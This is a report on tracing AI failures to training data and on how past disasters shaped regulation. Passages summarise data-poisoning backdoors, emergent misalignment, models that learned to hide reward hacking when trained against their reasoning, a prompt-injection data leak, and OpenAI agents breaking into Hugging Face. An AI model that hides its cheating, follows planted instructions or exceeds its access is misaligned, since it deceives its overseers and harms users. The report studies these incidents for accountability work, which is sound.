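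Researchers can apply the methods that need less computation to pretraining, but these have a mixed record. Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence from the training data that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact, then trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the questions that the model trained on the full data got right and the second model got wrong, because the removed sentences very probably explained the difference. They then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked as most influential for each answer showed the pattern or stated the fact.

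| What the sentences taught | Best share of the top ten |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars" but not "there are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in certain questions, and where words like "anymore" can appear | up to 51% |
| When to use "himself" or "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a general collection of text | 35% |
| Facts, in Wikipedia | 26% |

Many of the misses were at least related to the answer. In one analysis of the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris without France. Still, Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such mistakes could lead to "unwarranted blame". They used small models and trained each only once, although influence scores can change from run to run.

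When they retrained the models without the sentences that supported the facts, the share of facts the models got right fell only slightly, from 18.8% to 15.1% in the general collection and from 20.5% to 17.3% in Wikipedia. The models could presumably work out or guess many answers from related text. Similarly, a developer who deletes the obviously bad documents after an incident may find that the retrained model still fails.

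A claim is harder to trace to its training data when many documents repeat it. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, which it could only have learned from the documents they supplied. A method called TRAK found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact appeared in only one, but it found fewer than 10% of the right documents when each fact appeared in 50. Another method, EK-FAC, dropped from 70% to 45%. The case with 50 documents is more realistic, because false claims on the web are often repeated many times.

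Failures are hard to trace partly because the evidence weakens as a model learns. If the model gives the next word in a document a probability of p, the usual gradient for that word is proportional to 1 − p. A word that the model predicts with 99% confidence therefore counts for only a hundredth of what it would without that factor. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring words in each document, which raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points.

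A keyword search also did well in their tests, because the invented facts had distinctive names. In experiments by Sindlinger and colleagues, it found sentences with "himself" and "herself" perfectly. So it would make sense for investigators to try a keyword search before more elaborate methods. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models only weakly matched the real effect of filtering or reweighting data.

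### Experiments in which the data was known to be the cause

Researchers can avoid the search by choosing the bad data themselves. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. They asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. They called the effect emergent misalignment.

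The researchers also ran a version in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the broader misbehaviour did not appear. This is close to an ideal counterfactual test, since only the apparent reason for writing the code changed. A keyword search can fail in a case like this, because an investigator who started with a threat against humanity would have no reason to look at programming exercises.

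Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, tried to trace this kind of behaviour back to its training data. They fine-tuned models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, offensive opinions or mistakes in maths. They scored each model's answers for traits such as "evil", ranked the training examples by influence, removed the highest-ranked ones and retrained. The trait scores fell substantially in every case. The best results came from ranking examples by how much they strengthened the trait in general, as the model represents it internally, rather than by how much they contributed to a particular answer.

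This is encouraging for investigators, but half of the examples were bad, so the researchers were looking for something very common. Scoring 1,000 examples with influence functions took about 19 minutes, but a much simpler method took under a minute and often did about as well.

In the poisoning experiments by Souly and colleagues, the bad documents were a tiny fraction of the training data, so finding them would be much harder. Investigators who didn't know the trigger phrase might also have no strange output to trace.

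Some of those models had 500 poisoned documents in their training text, but 250 were enough to cause the fault. So no single document, nor even any half of them, would pass the counterfactual test, just as neither of the two bad temperature readings did.

### A fault that Google traced to its own training

Some causes are not in the data, and only the developer can find them. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed in October that Google had accidentally applied a penalty against shortcut-taking to the model's written reasoning, which it produces before answering, during a training run.

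Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's safety report. During the run, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions became 26% more common, while its use of words connected with reward hacking fell by 61%. That fall could easily have passed for an improvement. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

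Google also compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. In that run, hacking came up in the model's output roughly as often at the end as at the start. This is the same counterfactual test, except that it changes the reward signal instead of the data. It is good evidence about the cause, though it comes from a small run that was not part of any production model.

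*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who found that penalising a model for reasoning about reward hacking (cheating to score well) can teach it to hide what it does. No search through training documents would reveal this. An outsider who read the model's reasoning would see fewer mentions of cheating and might conclude that the model cheated less.

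Google is not the only developer to have made this kind of mistake. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar one, at least the company's second, in around 8% of the training episodes of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Methods for tracing faults in reinforcement learning are newer than those for tracing data. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) proposes a way to measure which pressures in training make a trait more common.

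### How several causes share the blame

An inquiry into an AI incident will usually find more than one cause. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as a chain of causes that can include the training data, the reward signal, the system's instructions, the tools it could use and its own errors of judgement. In one of their examples, an agent reads a web page with hidden malicious instructions and sends a user's private information to a stranger. Whoever wrote the instructions is at fault, but the developer may also have failed to filter what the agent read. Even the developer may be unable to separate the causes. When an update made ChatGPT excessively flattering in 2025, OpenAI said the problem might have come from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial.

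The public may pick a culprit before anyone has investigated. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from the messages that Twitter users sent it. Scherer (2016), in *Tay the Racist Chatbot*, noticed that headlines mostly blamed those users and not the company that had designed it to learn from them. He thought courts would have trouble blaming the users, because it seems unfair to hold any one person liable for bad behaviour that a system picked up from thousands of small contributions, and some people may not even know that a machine is learning from them. He expected the law to give developers some duty to protect their systems from corruption.

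Courts have ways of dealing with shared causes. When two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed, many hold both fire-setters responsible, even though neither passes the "but for" test. They could reason similarly about 500 poisoned documents. Statisticians can also divide responsibility with the Shapley value, which averages what each example contributes across all possible groups of examples, but Kowal and colleagues say this requires too much computation even for small models.

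### What standard of proof applies

A civil court usually asks whether a claim is more likely true than not, and a criminal court requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Legislators have no fixed standard of proof and can act on a statistical pattern. This difference could matter a great deal, because retraining a model often produces evidence about rates of failure rather than about one person's case.

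The model described earlier was wrong for 35% of the people in group B. If investigators retrained it with more data from that group and the error rate fell to 20%, the faulty data would be responsible for 15 errors per 100 people in the group. That is 15 of every 35 errors, or 43%. If one person with a wrong result sued, then on those figures alone, the error would more likely than not have happened anyway. If retraining had cut the error rate to 10%, the share would be 25 out of 35, or 71%, and the claimant would have a good case.

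The calculation assumes that the retrained model makes no new mistakes. Investigators might also get a better answer by running the claimant's own pictures through the retrained model, although another training run could give a different one. Even so, the same evidence could be strong enough to justify a rule on training but too weak for any individual to win in court.

### Who can inspect the training data

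The developer normally holds the reward settings, the saved versions of the model and, unless it came from someone else, the training data. Outsiders usually have only the finished product. A person who sues can ask the court to order disclosure, and the EU AI Act lets market surveillance authorities obtain the training data of high-risk systems to check them. Journalists and academics have no such right. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers keep logs of what their agents did and documentation of the system, and make both available to investigators on request.

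After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, called for independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations into the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR wants these researchers to be able to run the models themselves, read full transcripts, interview staff, and search the training data automatically to see how often similar incidents had occurred in training. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests removing parts of the data and measuring what changes, which would directly test whether that data contributed to the failure. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests quicker, narrower ones to establish the basic facts.

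OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at the company for a total of six days, according to their summary (reposted by beSpacific, 2026). Redwood Research says nearly all the data the three analysed came from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, but those earlier incidents were outside the scope of the investigation.

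## Drug and nuclear disasters that changed the law

The closest historical parallel to faulty training data is probably an American medicine with one bad ingredient, which killed about 100 people in 1937. Congress passed a new drug law the next year.

### The poisoned medicine of 1937

Sulfanilamide was an early drug against streptococcal infections, and doctors had used it safely as tablets and powder. In 1937 a salesman for the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee reported that customers wanted a liquid. The company's chief chemist found that the drug dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is related to antifreeze and destroys the kidneys. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company checked the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide". A few animal tests or a look through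 the medical journals would have revealed the danger, but the law required neither. Many of the dead were children with sore throats, and *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* puts the total death toll at 105.

Investigators found the cause quickly. On 11 October doctors in Tulsa, Oklahoma, told the American Medical Association that patients had died after taking an unfamiliar sulfanilamide product. The association obtained samples, asked the company for the formula, and isolated the solvent, diethylene glycol, in its own laboratory. Doctors also already had something like the counterfactual test from the previous section, because patients had taken the same drug as tablets without dying like this. That made the solvent the obvious suspect.

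The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to recover the medicine. They searched thousands of sales slips, tracked down Massengill's 200 salesmen, and recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. The FDA could seize the medicine only because it was misbranded. The word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no case. The company's owner said, "I do not feel that there was any responsibility on our part." The cause of the deaths was known by then, but he could still deny responsibility because selling an untested drug was legal.

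### What the deaths added to the 1938 Act

Congress already had a bill to replace a 1906 law. Officials and outside lawyers had drafted it in 1933, and Senator Royal Copeland of New York had been steering it since. *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, by Cavers, one of those lawyers, describes what held it up. Medicine makers wanted to limit the FDA's power to seize many shipments of a product at once. The Federal Trade Commission wanted to keep control of advertising. Apple growers, worried about limits on insecticide residues, wanted courts to have more power to overturn the government's rules. The Senate passed a version in March 1937, but the House had not acted on it when the deaths began.

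Cavers thinks the disaster could well have happened even if Congress had passed any of the earlier versions of the main bill. Those versions would have given the FDA a better reason to seize the medicine, but only once it was on sale. So Copeland introduced a separate bill that autumn to make companies show that a new drug was safe before they sold it. A fuller House version of his idea became part of the main bill, which President Roosevelt signed on 25 June 1938.

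The new-drug section required a company to send the government reports of its safety tests, a list of the drug's components and its exact composition, a description of how it made the drug, samples, and the proposed label. The company could start selling the drug after 60 days unless the government objected, for example because the tests were inadequate. Most of the Act took effect a year later, but this section applied immediately. Of the rules in these cases, it is the closest to a rule on AI training, because it covered the ingredients and production methods as well as the finished product.

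The FDA's *Part II*, a short official history of the Act, credits the public outcry with pushing the whole bill through Congress. Cavers gives the deaths a smaller role. He writes that the passage of some new law was seldom in doubt, and that the disaster was directly responsible for the new-drug section. By his account, the Federal Trade Commission won control of advertising in March 1938, and the House still voted for the apple growers' court review on 1 June, though negotiators later weakened it. The deaths seem to have changed the part of the bill on untested drugs and had much less effect on the other disputes. Theodore Ellenbogen, a government lawyer who later drafted amendments to the Act, said in an interview in the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974) that the new-drug section "came in almost accidentally".

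### Thalidomide and a law about effectiveness

The new-drug section proved useful in 1960, when an American company applied to sell thalidomide. This German sedative went on sale in more than 40 countries, and many women took it for morning sickness. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a new medical officer. In the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, FDA historian John Swann says she thought the evidence was closer to testimonials than to clinical research. She returned the application as incomplete before the 60 days ran out. The company complained to her superiors, who backed her. In early 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that the drug could damage nerves, and she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy.

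Late that year a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently linked thalidomide to a rare defect in which babies have very short or missing limbs. The drug caused 8,000 to 10,000 cases of birth defects worldwide. Swann counts about 17 cases in the United States, and in about seven of those the parents had brought the drug from abroad. The others happened because companies could give doctors unapproved drugs for trials. According to the Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, the company had distributed more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors. The Arizona congressman Morris Udall told his constituents in *Thalidomide* (1962) that there was nothing illegal about this.

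Meanwhile Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee was trying to bring down drug prices, partly by changing patent law. At one of his hearings, which began in 1959, a former drug company executive criticised the industry's advertising and said some of its products didn't work. Kefauver's 1961 bill included a requirement that drugs be proven effective, an idea that Ellenbogen recalled government officials had been considering before Kefauver did. The industry and the American Medical Association opposed the bill, and the White House gave it little support.

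The press had reported on thalidomide earlier in 1962 with little effect. In July Kefauver and his staff, who needed to revive the bill, gave the story of Kelsey's refusal to the *Washington Post*. The paper ran it on the front page, and it became national news. Lupo lists media coverage as one of the factors that determine how much an accident influences regulation. In this case, the coverage changed much more than the facts did. Both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously on 2 October.

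The main new requirement was for companies to prove a drug's effectiveness in well-controlled studies before selling it. This did not address the problem thalidomide had exposed, because thalidomide seemed to be an effective sedative and would probably have passed an effectiveness test. The existing safety requirement had already kept it out of American pharmacies. The Cato Institute (2024) makes this point in its magazine *Regulation*, disputing the common belief that Congress mainly gave the FDA more power over safety.

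Cato is right about the main requirement, but other parts of the law responded to the disaster. According to the FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*, the agency drafted some provisions specifically to prevent another thalidomide. Companies now needed the FDA's approval and could no longer just wait for a deadline to pass. They also had to report serious side effects. Patients in drug trials, which is how Americans had received thalidomide, had to give informed consent.

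*Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, finds that Congress removed most of Kefauver's provisions for increasing price competition. Even so, Richard McFadyen, the historian who interviewed Ellenbogen, thought there would probably have been no law without thalidomide. The disaster won the votes to pass the law, but much of the law's content came from existing proposals. A serious accident caused by bad training data could similarly help pass a bill about chatbot advertising or children's accounts, if that bill was already in committee.

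### Three nuclear accidents

On 28 March 1979, equipment faults and operators' mistakes turned a cooling failure at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania into a partial meltdown. The plant released very little radiation and nobody died immediately, but about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor accident and a cover-up, had opened 12 days earlier. After a presidential commission reported, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made major reforms to operator training, emergency planning and the way engineers allowed for human error. That December the industry set up its own body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, to inspect plants and put pressure on weak performers by comparing them with others.

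Other governments studied the accident, and some sent observers, but they did not negotiate a treaty. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a body linked to the United Nations, revised its voluntary safety guides. In 1982 it also began sending experts to review plants when countries asked.

The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 contaminated land across Europe. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days later. Within five months, governments had adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency. One requires countries to notify others of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, and the other arranges emergency assistance. Neither sets standards for building or running a reactor. Plant operators also formed a world association modelled on the American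 institute, which had been set up after an earlier accident.

The 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, as Chernobyl had, but internationally it led only to a non-binding action plan.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

AI governance researchers who compared these accidents with other crises have suggested that five conditions make an international agreement likely: a trusted institution with the right expertise already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, the important governments have compatible interests, and a workable solution is ready. The conditions are meant to explain treaties, but applying them to the two drug laws shows which of them matter for a national rule.

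| | Institution | Clear cause | Harm across borders | Political alignment | Solution ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide | Yes | Within days | No | Partial | Written afterwards |
| Thalidomide | Yes | After about five years | Yes | Only after the press coverage | Yes, mostly for other problems |
| Three Mile Island | Yes | Yes | No | Little reason for a treaty | For domestic reform |
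| Chernobyl | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fukushima | Yes | Yes | Limited | Not enough for a treaty | Partly in place since 1986 |

Chernobyl meets all five conditions and is the only one of the three nuclear accidents that quickly produced treaties. But the comparison with Fukushima doesn't show that all five were needed. The same agency existed in 2011, and the cause of the accident was clear. The obvious difference is that most of the damage from Fukushima was inside Japan. Governments also had less need for new treaties, because the conventions on notification and assistance were already in force.

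Political alignment is the hardest condition to test, because people tend to judge it by whether governments reached an agreement. In early 1986, few observers would have called the Soviet Union and the West aligned. Their interests aligned partly because of the accident, and it probably helped that the Soviet Union already belonged to the agency that ran the negotiations.

The drug laws suggest that a national rule needs less preparation than a treaty does. Harm across borders was irrelevant in 1937, and Copeland introduced the most important solution, the new-drug clause, only after the deaths. In 1962 Congress did not agree until the *Post* story, and then it voted unanimously. In both cases, though, there was already a competent agency and a larger bill that could carry new clauses. Five cases are too few to prove that these are the conditions that count, but they give some reason to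 think that a country could regulate AI training after an accident, long before any treaty on it.

An international agreement looks much harder to reach. No AI body has a position comparable to that of the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1986, which had decades of technical work behind it and members from both Cold War blocs. Companies' interests could also matter. Governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer in 1987, two years after scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole. By then the chemical company DuPont had profitable substitutes and supported regulation. AI developers can use cleaner or better-documented data, but they have no substitute for training data.

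### How a bad dataset differs from a bad solvent

A laboratory could find the poison by testing a sample of the elixir. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* reports that tests found exactly the ingredients Massengill had named. If the company had lied, the tests would have shown it. Investigators cannot check a finished AI model this way, because the methods for tracing its faults generally need the training data as well.

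Diethylene glycol is poisonous in any medicine, so removing it solved the problem. The skin cancer app's problem, by contrast, did not come from any single photograph in its dataset.

Thalidomide may therefore be a better parallel. The tablets contained what they were supposed to contain, so chemical analysis would not have revealed a manufacturing mistake. Doctors found the danger by noticing a pattern among patients, which was easier because the birth defect was normally so rare. Suppose a condition normally affects 1 baby in 100,000, and a drug causes 20 extra cases among 100,000 births. The total rises from 1 to 21, which doctors are likely to notice. If the condition normally affects 1 baby in 100, the same 20 cases raise the total from about 1,000 to 1,020, while chance alone often moves it by 30 in either direction. Similarly, an AI system that makes a common mistake slightly more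 common could do a lot of harm before anyone suspected it.

An AI model is sometimes easier to recall than a drug. A company that runs a model on its own computers can switch it off in minutes, whereas one FDA inspector in South Carolina searched graves for leftover bottles. But if the company has published the model's weights, nobody can recover all the copies.

The 1938 Act also shows that a regulator can sometimes block a harmful product without tracing the fault to its source. Kelsey did not know that thalidomide caused birth defects when she refused the application. She only had to judge that the company hadn't shown the drug was safe. A legislature could put the same burden on AI developers by requiring them to describe their training data and submit test results before release. This would help most with faults that ordinary testing can reveal, as animal tests would have revealed that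 the solvent was toxic, and much less with hidden triggers like those in the poisoning experiments.

### The disasters that people forget

These cases are famous largely because laws or treaties followed, so they make disasters look more likely to lead to regulation than they are. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 Act, notes that scholars now commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Like Lupo's history, that observation leaves out the disasters that didn't lead to regulation.

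When the FDA's commissioner, Walter Campbell, asked for a stronger law in 1937, he mentioned four dangers besides Elixir Sulfanilamide: dinitrophenol, which had blinded and killed people; cinchophen, a rheumatism remedy that damaged the liver; and misused thyroid and radium preparations. The FDA had also assembled an exhibition of harmful and useless products, which a journalist named the "Chamber of Horrors". The exhibition may have helped to keep a bill for a stronger law alive, but Congress still left it unfinished for more than four years. The press paid the bill little attention. By Cavers's count, it reached the front page of the *New York Times* only once, in a report of a disturbance in the Senate galleries.

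Campbell was arguing for a bill, and his list is not a fair sample of drug accidents. But the comparison is useful because all the products were sold in the same country, under the same agency and law. The elixir came from one company and killed people within a few weeks, while the other products caused harm more gradually. Campbell said in 1937 that dinitrophenol, which had gone on sale some years before, was still causing deaths and blindness.

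## The Uber test-car death of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first recorded case of a self-driving car killing a pedestrian. If people tend to blame AI incidents on something other than the AI, they should have done so here, because other explanations were easy to find. The safety driver, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone. Herzberg had taken methamphetamine and was crossing where signs told pedestrians not to.

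The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency, investigates transport accidents without assigning legal blame. Its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's own recordings.

### What the car detected

The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system, travelling at about 45 mph, the speed limit. The system detected objects with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Its software labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other", and predicted the object's path from that label and its earlier positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary.

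The software repeatedly changed its label for Herzberg, and each time it ignored her earlier positions. Speed and direction can't be calculated from a single position, so the software either treated a relabelled object as stationary or assumed it would follow the usual path for its new label.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
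| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternately | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, with a collision imminent |

She was walking across the road the whole time, and the software never predicted that.

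With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around Herzberg, but 0.3 seconds later it was too late to do so. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking when it detected an emergency, because false alarms might otherwise make it brake hard unnecessarily. The driver was supposed to step in, but the car did not alert her during that second. By the end of it, hard braking could no longer prevent the crash, and Uber had not allowed the software to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

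Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to save her. Uber limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it build up by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second, so the car needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, and only 1.2 seconds remained. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that the car would still have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph. Uber later raised the build-up limit from 5 to 20, which cuts the time to full braking to 0.35 seconds and would have made the impact slower.

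### Data, design or supervision

The software never recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian, and its training data may have been at fault. Software of this kind normally learns to recognise objects from labelled examples. If Uber's examples included few people pushing bicycles across a road at night, the fault would resemble the one in the skin cancer app. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical account of the software, covers its sensors, object labels and braking limits but not the data Uber trained it on.

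They did find a fault in the design, which "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More precisely, according to the main report, the software did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk meant to cross, but it could predict a crossing from her movements if it kept labelling her as a pedestrian. The design fault was therefore fatal partly because the software mislabelled her, and the wrong labels did more damage because it ignored her earlier positions. Better training data might have fixed the labels, but it would not have changed Uber's design decisions about crosswalks, earlier positions and braking.

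Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, its safety drivers had occasionally met jaywalkers, and it trained those drivers to watch for them. It had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. A British research centre recreated the crash with a dummy and a standard Volvo of the same model, and the car either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

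Supervision was also poor. The driver spent about a third of the trip looking down towards her phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, and could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, and its supervisors rarely checked the video of the driver.

The counterfactual test described earlier doesn't settle the matter, because several of these explanations could pass it. A watchful driver would probably have prevented the death, and Volvo's braking system might have. Uber also ran its September 2018 software on recordings of the crash. According to the company, the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, predicted that she would cross, and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. But this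 version included many changes, so the result doesn't show which of them mattered.

### Who took the blame

Herzberg was the first person to be blamed. The day after the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that Herzberg had come out of the shadows. Video from the car made the road look very dark, but investigators who visited at night found that the streetlights would have adequately lit the place where she crossed.

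The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its drivers as contributing factors, and traced both to an "inadequate safety culture". Uber's self-driving division had no safety plan covering the whole organisation and no dedicated safety manager. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

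The NTSB also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. NHTSA invited developers to submit reports on their own safety practices but did not require or evaluate them. Only 16 developers had submitted one, while 62 had a permit to test in California alone. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA make the reports compulsory and evaluate them.

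The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was the only person to face criminal charges. Uber quickly reached a private settlement with some of Herzberg's relatives, and in March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging the company, eight months before the NTSB published its criticism of Uber's safety culture. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation.

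Elish (2019) names this pattern in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation. In *Moral crumple zones*, the newspaper columnist John Naughton applies the idea to the Uber driver and to the operators at Three Mile Island.

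Elish's term fits Vasquez only in part. It describes someone who had little control over an automated system, while Vasquez could have taken over at any moment by touching the brake. She was also breaking company rules. But the research the NTSB cites consistently finds that people are bad at monitoring automation and notice failures less often when a system rarely fails. Vasquez had made the same trip 73 times without a crash. Uber had given her a job that people predictably do badly, and made her the main protection against faults it knew its software would have.

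A later accident shows what can happen when there is no safety driver to blame. In October 2023, a car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi in San Francisco. The taxi, run by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise, hit her and dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the next year. The consequences were far worse for Cruise than for Uber, although the pedestrian survived. The lack of a safety driver was not the only difference, because Cruise also made things worse for itself by not telling officials plainly about the dragging.

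### What states and cities did

Uber stopped its tests on public roads the day after Herzberg died. A week later, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state. The suspension was a direct result of the crash, but it applied only to Uber. When the NTSB reported in November 2019, any other developer could still test in Arizona exactly as Uber had. Tempe put up more signs against crossing and replaced a decorative brick path in the middle of the road with rocks to make it harder to walk there.

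Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, did more. Officials there told the NTSB that the crash had significantly influenced the state's guidance of July 2018. Developers testing above 25 mph had to put a second person in the front or give a lone driver extra training. Permits were voluntary, but all six developers testing in the state obtained one. A state task force had been working on the subject since 2016, so the crash seems to have changed the content of a policy the state was already preparing, much as the 1937 deaths changed the American drug bill.

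California's rules for cars with nobody inside took effect about two weeks after the crash, but the state had already approved them in February, so the crash did not prompt them.

Uber improved the software itself without an order from any regulator. By December 2018, when the company resumed testing, the system kept using an object's earlier positions after relabeling the object, took jaywalkers into account, and could brake hard to make a crash less severe. Two people rode in each car, and a camera sent an alert if the driver looked away for several seconds.

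### Federal law up to late 2026

When Herzberg died, Congress was considering bills to make driverless cars easier to introduce. The House had passed the SELF DRIVE Act in September 2017, and a Senate committee had approved a similar bill. Both would have allowed many more exemptions from vehicle standards and limited what states could regulate. Some senators had objected to the Senate bill before the crash, and both bills expired at the end of the session. The crash strengthened the objectors' case, so its main effect in Washington may have been to help stop Congress from loosening the rules. But the bills would also have required developers to submit safety reports, which is part of what the NTSB asked for a year later.

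In June 2021 NHTSA used its existing powers to order companies to report crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance, the most serious within a day. In 2025 the agency extended that deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes. The Tempe crash probably had little influence on the order. The NTSB had asked for safety plans before testing, not reports after crashes, and by 2021 there had been several deaths in cars with driver assistance such as Tesla's Autopilot.

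Congress returned to the subject in February 2026, when a House subcommittee approved a new SELF DRIVE Act by 12 votes to 11. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) says the bill would set safety standards, override state laws on driverless cars and allow cars without steering wheels. One of its two sponsors, the Michigan Democrat Debbie Dingell, withdrew her support and voted against it, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). In testimony for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, Brooks (2026) had called some of the vehicle bills before the subcommittee "anti-consumer gifts to industry".

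Driverless trucks and buses had more support. In May another House committee voted 62 to 2 for a large transport bill that included the first federal framework for them. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026), in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*, explain that each manufacturer would need a safety case showing that its vehicle was at least as safe as one with a human driver. Britain required the same kind of document for oil platforms after Piper Alpha. The bill would also write the crash-reporting order into regulation.

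The existing highway law was due to expire on 30 September. In July, a Senate committee chair was already planning to extend it to 11 December (Ogozalek, 2026, *Capito eyes highway extension through Dec. 11 in spending stopgap*). In mid-November, campaigners were still petitioning Democrats to abandon the new bill (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*).

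NHTSA is planning its own rules on how driverless cars must behave, with tests to measure their performance, and hopes to finish them before President Trump's term ends. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) links the plan to more recent failures. For example, cars run by Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to stop for school buses. These embarrassing failures seem to have done more than Herzberg's death to push NHTSA toward a federal rule on driving behaviour, though the agency also wants more driverless cars on the road and has proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars that no human will drive.

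These measures mostly cover testing on public roads, crash reports and the performance of finished vehicles. The safety case comes closest to a rule on training software, because a manufacturer would have to support its claims about the software in detail and might describe the training data to do so. The word "training" in the Pennsylvania guidance, the California permit rules and the truck bill refers to the training of human drivers and other staff.

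## Facial recognition trained on unrepresentative faces

Nobody has shown that training data contributed to the Uber crash, but researchers were blaming training data for errors in facial recognition before the public had heard of any wrongful arrests. Several American cities later banned the police from using the technology, so the case looks like good evidence that faulty training data can bring about regulation.

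### The Gender Shades study

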